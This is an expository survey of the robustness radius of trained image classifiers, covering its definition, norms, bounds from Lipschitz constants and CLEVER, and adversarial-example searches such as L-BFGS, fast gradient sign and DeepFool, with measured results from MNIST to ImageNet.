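# How large the robustness radius of trained deep networks is, and what determines it

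## The robustness radius and the 2013 finding that it is small

A neural network classifier assigns an input, most often an image, to one class from a fixed list. Its robustness radius at a given input is the size of the smallest change to that input that alters the prediction. For ordinary networks, that change is often too faint for a person to see. Two groups of researchers, one working on computer security and the other on deep networks, found this around 2013. Many researchers have since tried to measure the radius, prove bounds on it and explain why it is so small. Nearly all of that work concerns image classifiers, so applying its figures to other models, such as language models, would require separate evidence.

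### The definition

A classifier for k classes is a function that turns an input x, a list of n numbers, into k scores, one per class. Its prediction f(x) is the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the function's weights until the predictions match the labels on a set of training examples. The inputs at which the two highest scores are equal form the decision boundary. Since the scores vary continuously with the input, the prediction can change along a path through the input space only where the path meets that boundary.

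The radius is then the distance from x to the boundary. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes it as

ρ(x) = inf { ‖δ‖ : f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) }

where δ is the change to the input and ‖δ‖ is its size. The infimum, or greatest lower bound, stands in for a plain minimum because two classes tie exactly on the boundary. There may be no single smallest change that flips the prediction, only flipping changes whose sizes come as close as one likes to the distance. Other authors use other names for the same quantity. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, call it pointwise robustness, and Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, call it the maximal safe radius.

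The formula does not include the true label, so a network that mistakes a 4 for a 9 can have a very large radius at that image. The large radius means only that the wrong prediction is stable. Kwiatkowska and Zhang therefore distinguish between a prediction that stays fixed throughout a neighbourhood of x and one that stays equal to the true label there. The two properties coincide at inputs the network classifies correctly, and most measurements use only those inputs.

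A large enough change turns a 4 into a 9, and the prediction should then change. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, handle this with a second classifier that represents how a human would label any input, including inputs that are no longer natural photographs. They require an adversarial example to lie within a stated distance of x and to have the same human label as x. The network must also classify x correctly and the altered version incorrectly. A small radius is a defect only because the boundary where the human label changes lies further away. Experimenters rarely measure that boundary. They choose a size of change that they take to be harmless and stay below it.

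### Norms and units

Papers report the size of a change in several ways, so their numbers can't always be compared directly. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. Some authors divide the ℓ2 norm by √n to get the root-mean-square change per pixel. Others divide it by the ℓ2 norm of the input to get a relative size. Zhao points out that neither ℓ2 nor ℓ∞ perfectly models what people perceive; each is useful because it defines exactly which changes are allowed.

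Some papers let pixels run from 0 to 255 and others from 0 to 1, which makes their radii easy to misread. Bastani and colleagues ignore changes larger than 20 in the ℓ∞ norm on the 0–255 scale, which is 20/255, or about 0.078, on the 0–1 scale. All figures below use the 0–1 scale unless otherwise noted.

For any change δ to an input of n values,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖2 ≤ √n · ‖δ‖∞

and the same chain holds for the radii in the two norms. The gap can be wide. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has n = 784 and √n = 28. Shifting every pixel of it by 0.05 gives an ℓ∞ size of 0.05 and an ℓ2 length of 1.4. Turning one black pixel fully white gives an ℓ2 length of 1, which is shorter, and an ℓ∞ size of 1, which is twenty times larger. For a 32 by 32 colour image n is 3,072 and √n is about 55, so there is even more room between the two. Comparing an ℓ2 radius on one dataset with an ℓ∞ radius on another is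 close to meaningless unless someone does the conversion, and even then the inequality only gives a range.

### From one radius to robust accuracy

Each input has its own radius, so a network has a distribution of radii. Most papers report one point on that distribution, the robust accuracy at a given ε. This is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and whose radius exceeds ε.

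Suppose a network gets nine of ten test images right, with radii 0.3, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.7, 2.2 and 3.5. Its robust accuracy is 90% at ε = 0 (its ordinary accuracy), 50% at ε = 1 and 20% at ε = 2. The nine radii average about 1.4. None of these numbers can be worked out from the others. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) recommend plotting accuracy against the permitted size of change, a plot they call a security evaluation curve. If the radii are exact, this curve gives their full distribution for the correctly classified inputs.

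Bastani and colleagues propose two statistics that recover some of the information lost by measuring robustness at a single ε. The adversarial frequency at ε is the share of inputs with radius at most ε, and the adversarial severity is the average radius among those inputs. For example, two networks may both fail on half of all images at ε = 1, but if the radii of those images cluster near 0.9 in one network and near 0.1 in the other, their severities will be about 0.9 and 0.1.

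In practice, researchers know only bounds on these radii. Finding a changed input with a different prediction shows that the radius is no larger than that change. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) uses attacks this way, as upper bounds on the distance to the boundary. A failed search doesn't establish a lower bound, since a better search might succeed. That takes a mathematical proof that no change up to a given size alters the prediction. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe exact computation of the radius as intractable. According to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), the standard procedure is to run a verification program at a series of ε values chosen by binary search. The largest ε at which the program can still prove the prediction correct is called the critical ε.

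### Evasion attacks on simpler classifiers

Security researchers studied the problem before deep learning researchers did. Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get spam past a linear filter. Such a filter adds up a weight for each word. For some years people hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to fool. One group reported in 2013 that its strongest attack on a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files.

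Biggio and Roli argue that this attack suited linear classifiers but revealed little about nonlinear ones. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 paper posted online by Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), addressed this gap with an attack that uses the gradient, the vector that gives the direction in which the classifier's score increases fastest. Starting from a malicious file, the attack steps repeatedly against the gradient of the "malicious" score, staying within a fixed distance of the original. In the PDF experiment, the inputs were counts of about 100 keywords, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove any. Five to ten additions were enough to get almost any file past a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat surface. The attack worked nearly as well when the attacker had no access to the real classifier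 and trained a substitute on 100 other files.

Biggio and colleagues considered searching for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, but decided against it because a defender could undo such an attack by slightly adjusting the decision threshold. Instead, they measured how often classifiers fail when the size of the change is limited. This gives points on the distribution of radii, but not the radius for any individual file.

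One of their results shows that a weak attack can make a model look robust, a caution that applies to everything below. Small neural networks at first seemed much more robust than the support vector machines. Far from the boundary, however, the networks' score was almost flat, so the gradient was close to zero and the descent stopped almost where it started. When the researchers added a term that pulled the altered file towards known harmless ones, evasion of the same networks became far more successful. The first attack had given a poor upper bound on the networks' robustness radius.

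### The search for the closest misclassified image

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it to another class. By Biggio and Roli's account, they wanted to understand what deep networks had learned, and expected the change to show up in the background or in the shape of the object. The change they found was almost invisible.

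They posed the question as an optimisation problem. Given an image x and a wrong label l, find the change r with the smallest ℓ2 length such that the network assigns x + r to class l and every pixel of x + r stays between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard, so they replaced it with an easier problem, which is to minimise

c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)

with the same limits on the pixels. The loss is low when the network gives label l a high probability. The constant c sets how much the length of the change counts against that aim. With c very large the best r is close to zero and the prediction does not move; with c very small the prediction moves but r may be needlessly long. A line search over c looks for a value that gives a short change and a switched label. For each c the minimisation itself used L-BFGS, a standard method that estimates the curvature of a function from its recent gradients,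 in a version that respects limits on the variables.

If the loss were convex, this procedure would find the true minimum. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the result is only an upper bound on the distance to class l. It is also an upper bound on the robustness radius, which may be smaller than the distance to l because another wrong class may be nearer.

### How small the distances were

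Most of the experiments used MNIST, which has 60,000 training examples of handwritten digits as 28 by 28 greyscale images. For every network they tried and every image, the researchers found a misclassified version close to the original. The table gives the average root-mean-square change per pixel that reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. The last column multiplies this change by 28 to give an approximate ℓ2 length.

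| Model | Test error | Average distortion per pixel | ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weight penalty 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| Linear, weight penalty 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.10 | 2.8 |
| Linear, weight penalty 1 | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.6 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.8 |
| Autoencoder with classifier on top | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.4 |

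The networks with hidden layers use sigmoid units, which apply a smooth S-shaped function to a weighted sum. The researchers first trained the autoencoder, a layer of 400 units, to reconstruct digits, then placed a simple classifier on top and left the layer unchanged. The weight penalty is a term in the training loss that grows with the size of the weights.

For the network with 100 units per layer, the average change has an ℓ2 length of 0.058 × √784, or about 1.6. MNIST pixels have a mean of roughly 0.13 and a standard deviation of roughly 0.31, so a typical digit image has a length of a little over 9. The average change is therefore about a sixth of the image's length, which is small but can be visible as a faint speckle on a plain black background.

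The more accurate models did not have larger distances. The two sigmoid networks make far fewer errors than any of the linear models, but their distances are about the same as that of the linear model with the lightest penalty. Among the linear models, the distance more than doubles as the penalty grows, while the test error nearly triples. The heaviest penalty was deliberately extreme, to test whether adversarial examples would still exist, and they did. Linear models also have small radii, so the cause cannot be specific to deep networks.

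The result that drew attention was for AlexNet, the deep network that had won the 2012 ImageNet competition in recognising objects in photographs. It misclassified images after an average distortion of 0.0065, measured over 64 randomly chosen examples. If that figure uses the same formula and scale as the MNIST ones, it is less than two steps on the 0–255 scale. Per pixel, that is about a ninth of the distortion for the 100-unit MNIST network. But AlexNet's input has about 150,000 values, so the ℓ2 length is roughly 2.5, which is longer than on MNIST. Which network has the smaller radius depends on whether distortion is measured per pixel or by ℓ2 length. The AlexNet figure may also be a loose upper bound on the radius, because the published examples were all misclassified as "ostrich", and changing a school bus's label to ostrich should usually take more distortion than changing it to the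 nearest class.

Szegedy and colleagues obtained similar images for a car detector built on a network of about a billion parameters, and they computed bounds on how much each layer of AlexNet can amplify a change. But most of their quantitative evidence comes from small, fully connected networks on MNIST. For AlexNet, they report a single average over 64 images, without the spread.

### Random noise and other networks

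The networks tolerated random noise of about the same size as the adversarial changes. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ has a root-mean-square size of about σ, so it can be compared directly with the distortions in the table. Noise of 0.1, larger than the adversarial change for either sigmoid network, caused no errors on the training images tested. Noise of 0.3 caused errors on 5% of them for the smaller network and 4.3% for the larger. At a standard deviation of 1, a person could hardly read the digits, but accuracy was still 51%. That noise is around sixteen times as large as an adversarial change that reduces accuracy to zero.

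The robustness radius is very different from the tolerance for noise, because the radius depends on the worst direction and a random direction is almost never close to it.

To test whether the worst direction was an accident of one training run, the researchers split the MNIST training set into two halves of 30,000 images. They trained two networks of different shapes on one half and a third network on the other, then built adversarial examples for each network from the test images. The average distortions were between 0.058 and 0.062, so the distance was no larger on images the networks had never seen.

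Examples made for a network trained on one half of the training data fooled a network trained on the other half only 5% to 8% of the time. Noise of the same size gave an error rate of a little over 2%, about the same as on unaltered images. This weak effect became much stronger when the researchers lengthened each change to 0.1 per pixel while keeping its direction. Error rates on networks trained on the other half then rose to between 22% and 50%, against less than 3% for noise of that size. Examples fooled the other network more often when the two networks had different architectures but were trained on the same half, and one set of lengthened examples did so 98% of the time.

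A minimal adversarial example probably lies just past one network's boundary, with the other network's boundary somewhat further out in much the same direction. If so, the small radius comes at least partly from the data and training method the networks share, and one unlucky set of weights cannot fully explain it.

### The "pockets" guess

Szegedy and colleagues tried to explain how a network could classify more than 98% of new digits correctly and yet misclassify an input very close to nearly every one of them. They suggested that adversarial examples occupy low-probability "pockets" of the input space, which random sampling around an image would hardly ever hit. In their closing discussion, they compared the set of adversarial examples to the rational numbers, which have zero total length but lie arbitrarily close to every point on the number line. Adversarial examples distributed this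 way would almost never appear in a test set but would be near every test image. The researchers offered this as a possible explanation and said they did not know how often adversarial examples occur.

Taken literally, the comparison cannot be right, because the scores are continuous. An image whose top score is strictly ahead therefore has a ball of identically classified images around it, which contains no adversarial examples. By the same argument, any input that the network clearly misclassifies has a ball of misclassified inputs around it, and that ball has nonzero volume. The comparison can be right only in the looser sense that the misclassified regions are close, small and scattered.

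Their own experiment gives some reason to doubt even that. When they lengthened the adversarial changes from about 0.06 to 0.1, the network they had made them for still misclassified all of them, so the wrong region did not end just behind the boundary. It would also be odd for networks trained on separate data to share scattered pockets. Much later, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the boundary directly in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* and found it close to the input throughout large, continuous subspaces.

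## The radius near an input as margin divided by gradient

For a linear classifier, the robustness radius is the margin (the predicted class's score minus its rival's) divided by the size of the margin's gradient. For a network, this fraction is only an estimate. Replacing the gradient at the input with the largest gradient anywhere nearby gives a proved lower bound, but that largest gradient is hard to find.

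### The exact formula for linear classifiers

With two classes, a linear classifier computes w·x + b, where w is a list of n weights and b is a constant. It predicts one class when the result is positive and the other when it is negative. Adding a change δ to the input moves the result by w·δ. To reach the decision boundary, δ must cancel the whole of w·x + b, and Hölder's inequality limits how much a change of a given size can do:

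|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖q · ‖δ‖p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The norm on the weights is the dual of the norm on the change. ℓ2 is its own dual, while the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the sum of the absolute values. Some change always reaches the limit. In ℓ2 it points straight along w, and in ℓ∞ it moves every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of that pixel's weight. The radius is therefore exactly

ρ(x) = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖q

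With more classes, each rival class j has its own flat boundary with the predicted class c, and the radius is the distance to the nearest one:

ρ(x) = min over j ≠ c of [(w_c − w_j)·x + b_c − b_j] / ‖w_c − w_j‖q

*Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) gives this multi-class form without the constants. It also shows how to keep every pixel between 0 and 1, a restriction that can only lengthen the shortest change.

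Suppose an image has four pixels, all at 0.5, and a linear classifier assigns it to class A. The score for A is 0.6 higher than the score for B and 1.0 higher than the score for C. The weights of A minus those of B are (3, 0, 0, 0), and the weights of A minus those of C are (2, −2, 2, −2).

| Rival | Lead of A | ℓ2 norm of weight difference | ℓ1 norm | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
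| B | 0.6 | 3 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 1.0 | 4 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The ℓ2 radius is 0.2, and darkening the first pixel by 0.2 reaches the boundary with B. The ℓ∞ radius is 0.125, and shifting all four pixels by 0.125 reaches the boundary with C. The nearest class depends on the norm, and it isn't always the class with the second-highest score.

Multiplying every weight and constant by 10 raises the leads to 6 and 10, but the norms in the denominators also grow tenfold, so both radii stay the same. If a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, the probability of A rises from 52% to 99.7%. High confidence is therefore not evidence of a large radius. The terminology makes this easy to miss because some papers, including *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), use "margin" for the distance in the input space and "logit margin" for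 the difference in scores.

### Many small changes that add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used the ℓ∞ version of the formula to explain why radii are small. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel, which discards differences below 1/255, so a classifier's output should not depend on smaller ones. If an attacker may change each pixel by at most ε, the perturbation ε·sign(w) changes the score the most, by ε‖w‖1. If the average weight has size m and the image has n pixels, this change equals εmn, so it grows with the number of pixels even when ε is tiny.

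For example, a standard ImageNet image has 150,528 inputs. If every weight is 0.01 or −0.01 and ε is 1/255, coordinated changes move the score by about 5.9. Changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel and typically move it by about 0.015. That fits the earlier finding that networks tolerate random noise as large as an adversarial change.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable to small input changes because they are too linear, whereas earlier explanations had blamed extreme nonlinearity. In their account, networks are too linear because designers choose units that behave almost linearly to make training easier. They tested this with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step that moves each pixel by ε in the direction that raises the training loss. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, the error rate was 99.9% for a linear softmax classifier and 89.4%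 for a maxout network, whose units output the largest of several weighted sums. For logistic regression separating 3s from 7s, error rose from 1.6% to 99%. In that case, the step is provably the most damaging change that moves no pixel by more than ε.

Two further results fit the argument. A maxout network's ten scores formed nearly straight line segments along the step direction, and the wrong prediction persisted over a wide range of ε. When the linear classifier also misclassified an adversarial example made for the maxout network, it chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For an RBF network, whose confidence falls with distance from a learned centre, the corresponding figure was only 54.3%. The RBF network still misclassified 55.4% of images at ε = 0.25, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%.

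The experiment is weaker evidence of how large the radius is. Moving all 784 pixels by 0.25 gives an ℓ2 length of 7, about three to four times the average distances that Szegedy and colleagues found for their nonlinear MNIST models. The experiment shows that most of the maxout network's ℓ∞ radii are below 0.25 and that the gradient is a useful direction, but not that a linear formula would predict the radius. The RBF comparison also involves a weak classifier, and the deeper versions Goodfellow and colleagues tried that resisted the attack had high error even on their training data.

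### Linear models with a large radius

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the argument considers only the denominator. The change in score grows with n, but so does w·x if the weights and pixels keep the same distribution, so the ratio doesn't change. They enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear support vector machine on each version. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. The perturbations that caused 99% of the test digits to be misclassified had an ℓ2 length of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones, which are both root-mean-square changes of about 0.16 per pixel. Enlarging an image adds no new detail, so this shows only that increasing the number of pixels doesn't by itself shrink the radius. It doesn't show whether the gradients of trained networks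 grow with dimension.

They also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Each image has 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black for one class and white for the other. A linear support vector machine trained on 5,000 images of each class separates the classes perfectly, with weights near zero on the left and nearly equal on the right. To reach the boundary, an attacker must turn the right half grey, which gives an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.5 and an ℓ2 radius of about 35. This model is linear and has 10,000 inputs, so linearity and high dimension together are not enough to make a classifier fragile.

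Tanay and Griffin explain small radii by the tilt of the decision boundary. Suppose each input has two values. The first is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the second is always 0. The weights (1, 0) classify everything correctly with a radius of 1. The weights (1, 10) give the same scores on all the data, but the radius is only 1/√101, or about 0.1, because the boundary has tilted along a direction in which the data never vary. Real images vary very little in many directions, so a classifier can tilt along them with almost no loss of accuracy.

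In experiments with support vector machines, the tilt depended on regularisation. A strong penalty on the weights produced a classifier close to one that simply compares an image with the average of each class, while a weak penalty let the classifier overfit the training data by tilting, so much smaller changes fooled it. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the idea to networks and conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt.

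The toy problem is a counterexample to the claim that linear behaviour in many dimensions is sufficient to cause adversarial examples. Tilting is still consistent with the formula, and it offers a reason why the gradient, its denominator, can be large when the margin is ordinary. It is less clear how far this applies to deep networks, because Tanay and Griffin worked out the mathematics only for linear classifiers. They also point out that the changes that fool linear models on MNIST are visible and resemble an average 3 minus an average 7, while those that fool GoogLeNet, a deep ImageNet network, look like noise.

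### The first-order estimate for a network

For a network with scores s₁, …, s_k that predicts class c, let g_j(x) = s_c(x) − s_j(x) be its lead over class j. Near x, each lead is approximately linear, and its gradient ∇g_j(x) takes the place of the weight difference. This gives the estimate

ρ(x) ≈ min over j ≠ c of g_j(x) / ‖∇g_j(x)‖q

*Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (Jakubovitz and Giryes, 2018) gives the ℓ2 version of the linear formula. The formula comes from DeepFool, an attack that applies it repeatedly.

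The estimate is inaccurate when the gradient changes between the input and the boundary. Suppose that along the most damaging direction the lead at distance t is 2 − 2t − 2t². At the input the lead is 2 and its slope has size 2, so the estimate is 1. Because the slope steepens, the lead reaches zero earlier, at about 0.62. If the lead were instead 2 − 2t + 0.6t², the estimate would still be 1, but the lead would never fall below one third, so the nearest boundary would lie in another direction.

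Saturation can cause much larger errors. If a two-class network has a lead of 10 and a gradient of norm 20, the estimate is 0.5. Softmax converts that lead into a probability of 99.995%, where the curve is almost flat. Applying the formula to the difference between the two probabilities gives a numerator of about 1, a gradient of about 0.0018 and an estimate of about 550, although the boundary hasn't moved. Using the scores before softmax avoids this problem, but saturated units deeper in the network can flatten the scores too. Researchers call it gradient masking when a network's gradients are not useful for finding adversarial examples, as *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) puts it.

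Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, tested how well the gradient's direction leads to the nearest change of prediction. For each test image and each rival class, they followed a straight line along the gradient of the lead over that class until the prediction changed. They kept the shortest of these distances and compared it with the distance found by a much slower search. The table gives average ℓ2 distances. Their units depend on how the researchers normalised each dataset, so only the ratios are comparable between rows.

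| Dataset | Along the gradient | Slow search | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 1.65 | 1.33 | 1.24 |
| German traffic signs | 3.67 | 2.62 | 1.40 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.74 | 0.42 | 1.78 |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 1.09 | 0.49 | 2.22 |

The slow search itself gives only an upper bound on the radius, so the true ratios may be higher.

For smooth classifiers, Brau and colleagues prove that the straight-line distance is at most twice the true distance within a band around the boundary. The band is wide when gradients are large and curvature is low. On the CIFAR-10 images they sampled, this bound held for every image within 0.17 of the boundary, well below the average distance of 0.49. On MNIST it held up to 0.72. The direction is therefore most reliable for images already close to being misclassified.

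This comparison doesn't test the fraction itself, which also assumes that the slope stays constant along the line. The available indirect evidence is mixed. Brau and colleagues report that DeepFool takes about three steps to converge, which suggests that applying the formula once often stops short of the boundary. But Jakubovitz and Giryes found that the overall size of the gradients in an ordinarily trained MNIST network averaged 0.14 at the original images and 0.19 at the versions altered by DeepFool. Steeper gradients near the boundary would make the estimate too large.

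### A guarantee from the largest nearby gradient

To turn the estimate into a lower bound, Hein and Andriushchenko replaced the gradient at x with the largest gradient in a ball around it. The lead at x + δ equals the lead at x plus the accumulated effect of the gradient along the path between them. By Hölder's inequality, that effect can't exceed the length of δ times the largest gradient norm on the path. So if B(x, R) is the ball of radius R around x, the prediction stays the same for every change no larger than

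min { R, min over j ≠ c of g_j(x) / max over y in B(x, R) of ‖∇g_j(y)‖q }

The maximum in the denominator is the local Lipschitz constant of the lead. The guarantee cannot exceed R because the argument covers only changes that stay inside the ball. A larger ball allows a larger guarantee but may contain steeper gradients, so one picks the R that gives the largest guarantee. In the example where the lead is 2 − 2t − 2t², suppose the gradient norm within distance R never exceeds 2 + 4R. The best choice is R = 0.5, which guarantees a radius of 0.5. The true radius is 0.62, and the first-order estimate was 1.

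Hein and Andriushchenko argue that a global Lipschitz constant, which covers all possible inputs, is the wrong quantity. An ideal robust classifier would be nearly constant within each class and change steeply between classes, and the steep zones alone would set its global constant. The global constant is simpler to use, however, because the same number applies to every image.

They compared the two guarantees on networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. Without regularisation, the global guarantee averaged 69% of the local one on MNIST and 22% on CIFAR-10. With dropout, which switches off random units during training, the CIFAR-10 average was 13%. They could compute the local bound because it has a manageable formula for a network with one hidden layer, but the computation this method needs grows rapidly with depth.

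### How loose a global bound is for AlexNet

The usual way to bound a deep network's global constant is to bound each layer separately and multiply the results. Szegedy and colleagues published such bounds for AlexNet. They are 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected layers, and their product is about 790,000. This product leaves out the contrast-normalisation layers, which have their own constants, and the max-pooling layers, which can't amplify a change.

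The difference between two scores can change at most √2 times as fast as the full list of scores, so a margin of 10 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 10 / (√2 × 790,000), or about 0.000009. The adversarial changes found for AlexNet had an average length of roughly 2.5, about 280,000 times larger. If pixels run from 0 to 1, the smallest change an 8-bit image can represent is one step in one pixel, which has a length of 0.004 and is already too large for the guarantee to cover.

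Each layer's bound is set by the direction that the layer amplifies most. The product of the bounds would be accurate only if one change to the input lined up with that direction at each of the eight layers and every unit that carried it was active. Szegedy and colleagues warned that large bounds don't imply that adversarial examples exist, although small ones rule them out.

Computing the Lipschitz constant exactly would remove the looseness of the product, but this is hard even for very simple networks. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026) prove in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* that deciding whether the global ℓ2 constant reaches a given threshold is NP-complete for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and all output weights equal to one. Even an exact global constant would describe the network only at its steepest point, which may be far from the image in question.

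A function can have a small Lipschitz constant and still be accurate. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) shows that for two classes a distance c apart, some function with Lipschitz constant 2/c classifies every example correctly and keeps its prediction under any change smaller than c/2. Finding such a function by training is difficult. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) covers networks whose training controls the constant from the start, which makes the bound much tighter.

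### CLEVER, an estimate from sampled gradients

For a large, ordinarily trained network, the global bound is useless and the local constant is too expensive to compute. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed to estimate the local constant by sampling. Their score, CLEVER, takes four steps for an image and a rival class:

1. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball around the image, compute the norm of the lead's gradient at each and keep the largest.
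2. Repeat this 500 times to get 500 maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. Extreme value theory allows only three families of distributions for the maximum of many samples, and this one has a finite upper end.
4. Take that upper end as the local Lipschitz constant and divide the lead by it.

The method needs about half a million gradients per image and class, which is feasible even for ImageNet networks. Weng and colleagues compared the scores with distances found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, a strong method for finding small ℓ2 changes that alter the prediction. The table shows averages for changing the prediction to the runner-up class.

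| Network | Attack distance | CLEVER score |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 7-layer convolutional | 1.50 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, 7-layer convolutional | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 1.13 | 1.38 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | 0.26 | 0.60 |

In the first four rows, the score is about 60% to 80% of the attack distance, which is plausible for a lower bound. In the last two, it is higher than the attack distance. A true lower bound can't exceed the distance of a successful attack, so the score must be wrong for at least some images. On Inception-v3, the score exceeded the attack distance for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class, compared with at most 4% on ResNet-50 and MobileNet.

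A likely weakness is that the method samples most gradients far from the input. The experiments used a ball of radius 5, and in 3,072 dimensions more than 99% of such a ball's volume lies further than 4.99 from its centre. On CIFAR-10, nearly all the sampled gradients therefore come from points about 25 times as far from the input as the nearest misclassified image.

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives a counterexample in which a staircase function in front of a fragile network rounds each pixel to one of 255 levels. The images look the same and the network stays about as fragile, but the gradient is zero almost everywhere, so every sample returns zero and CLEVER treats the network as constant. The theory behind CLEVER excludes functions with jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a very steep ramp. The ramps satisfy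 the theory's assumptions, and making them narrower can make the chance of sampling a nonzero gradient arbitrarily small. Rounding in computer arithmetic can have the same effect when sigmoid units saturate, and CLEVER gives no warning when this happens.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that they designed the score for people who can inspect the whole network. CLEVER uses the network's outputs before softmax, which avoids saturation, and samples many points, which should escape a small flat patch around the image. For a staircase or similar layer, they keep the layer when computing the output but treat it as the identity when computing gradients. They tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network with two masking layers, one cutting each colour to 3 bits and one applying JPEG compression. The average score for the runner-up class was 0.142 without masking,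 0.102 with the colour reduction and 0.115 with JPEG, so masking no longer inflated it.

They also derived a bound that uses curvature. If the lead is γ, its gradient at the image has norm b and its curvature nearby is at most a, the guaranteed ℓ2 radius is (−b + √(b² + 2aγ)) / a, provided this radius stays within the region where the curvature limit holds. In the example with γ = 2, b = 2 and a = 4, the bound gives 0.62, which is the exact radius. In practice, they also had to estimate a by sampling. On a CIFAR-10 network with smooth units and a random target class, the curvature version averaged 0.036 and the original score 0.049, compared with an attack distance of 0.264.

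The reply deals with masking that the evaluator knows about and can bypass, but offers no way to detect masking that nobody has noticed. Goodfellow's other objection, that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound", doesn't depend on masking, and the scores that exceed the attack distances come from networks with no defence.

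## Upper bounds from searching for the nearest misclassified point

The size of any change to an input that alters the network's prediction is an upper bound on the robustness radius, even if a crude search found it. When several attacks run on the same image, the smallest successful change gives the best bound. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that extra computation can only tighten this bound. Different attacks on the same network can give bounds that differ by a factor of three or more.

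### How DeepFool works

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, turned the radius formula for linear classifiers into a search by applying it again and again. For an image that the network assigns to class c, the ℓ2 version works as follows:

1. At the current point x, compute the lead g_j(x) over every other class j, and the gradient of each lead.
2. Treat each lead as linear. The boundary with class j is then a flat surface at distance |g_j(x)| / ‖∇g_j(x)‖2.
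3. Pick the class whose surface is nearest and move straight onto that surface, which means subtracting g_j(x)·∇g_j(x) / ‖∇g_j(x)‖2² from x.
4. If the prediction is still c, go back to the first step from the new point. Otherwise stop and add up all the moves.
5. Multiply the total change by 1.02.

The 2% overshoot is needed because the moves can approach the boundary without ever crossing it. Suppose the lead at distance t along some line is 2 − 2t + 0.4t², which reaches zero at t = 1.382. The first three moves end at 1, 1.333 and 1.381, all short of the boundary. Multiplying 1.381 by 1.02 gives 1.409, which is past it. With two classes, the procedure is Newton's method for finding a zero of a function. The ℓ∞ version uses the ℓ1 norm in the second step and changes the move to match.

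DeepFool is greedy, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say it may not find the smallest change that causes misclassification. They believe it comes close in practice, usually in fewer than three steps.

### The 2015 measurements

The table gives the average ratio of the change's ℓ2 norm to the image's ℓ2 norm. The last column gives results for the slower search that Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013.

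| Network and dataset | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | 2013 search |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Network-in-Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.12 | 0.024 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.13 | 0.039 |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 | 0.035 | – |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | 0.047 | – |

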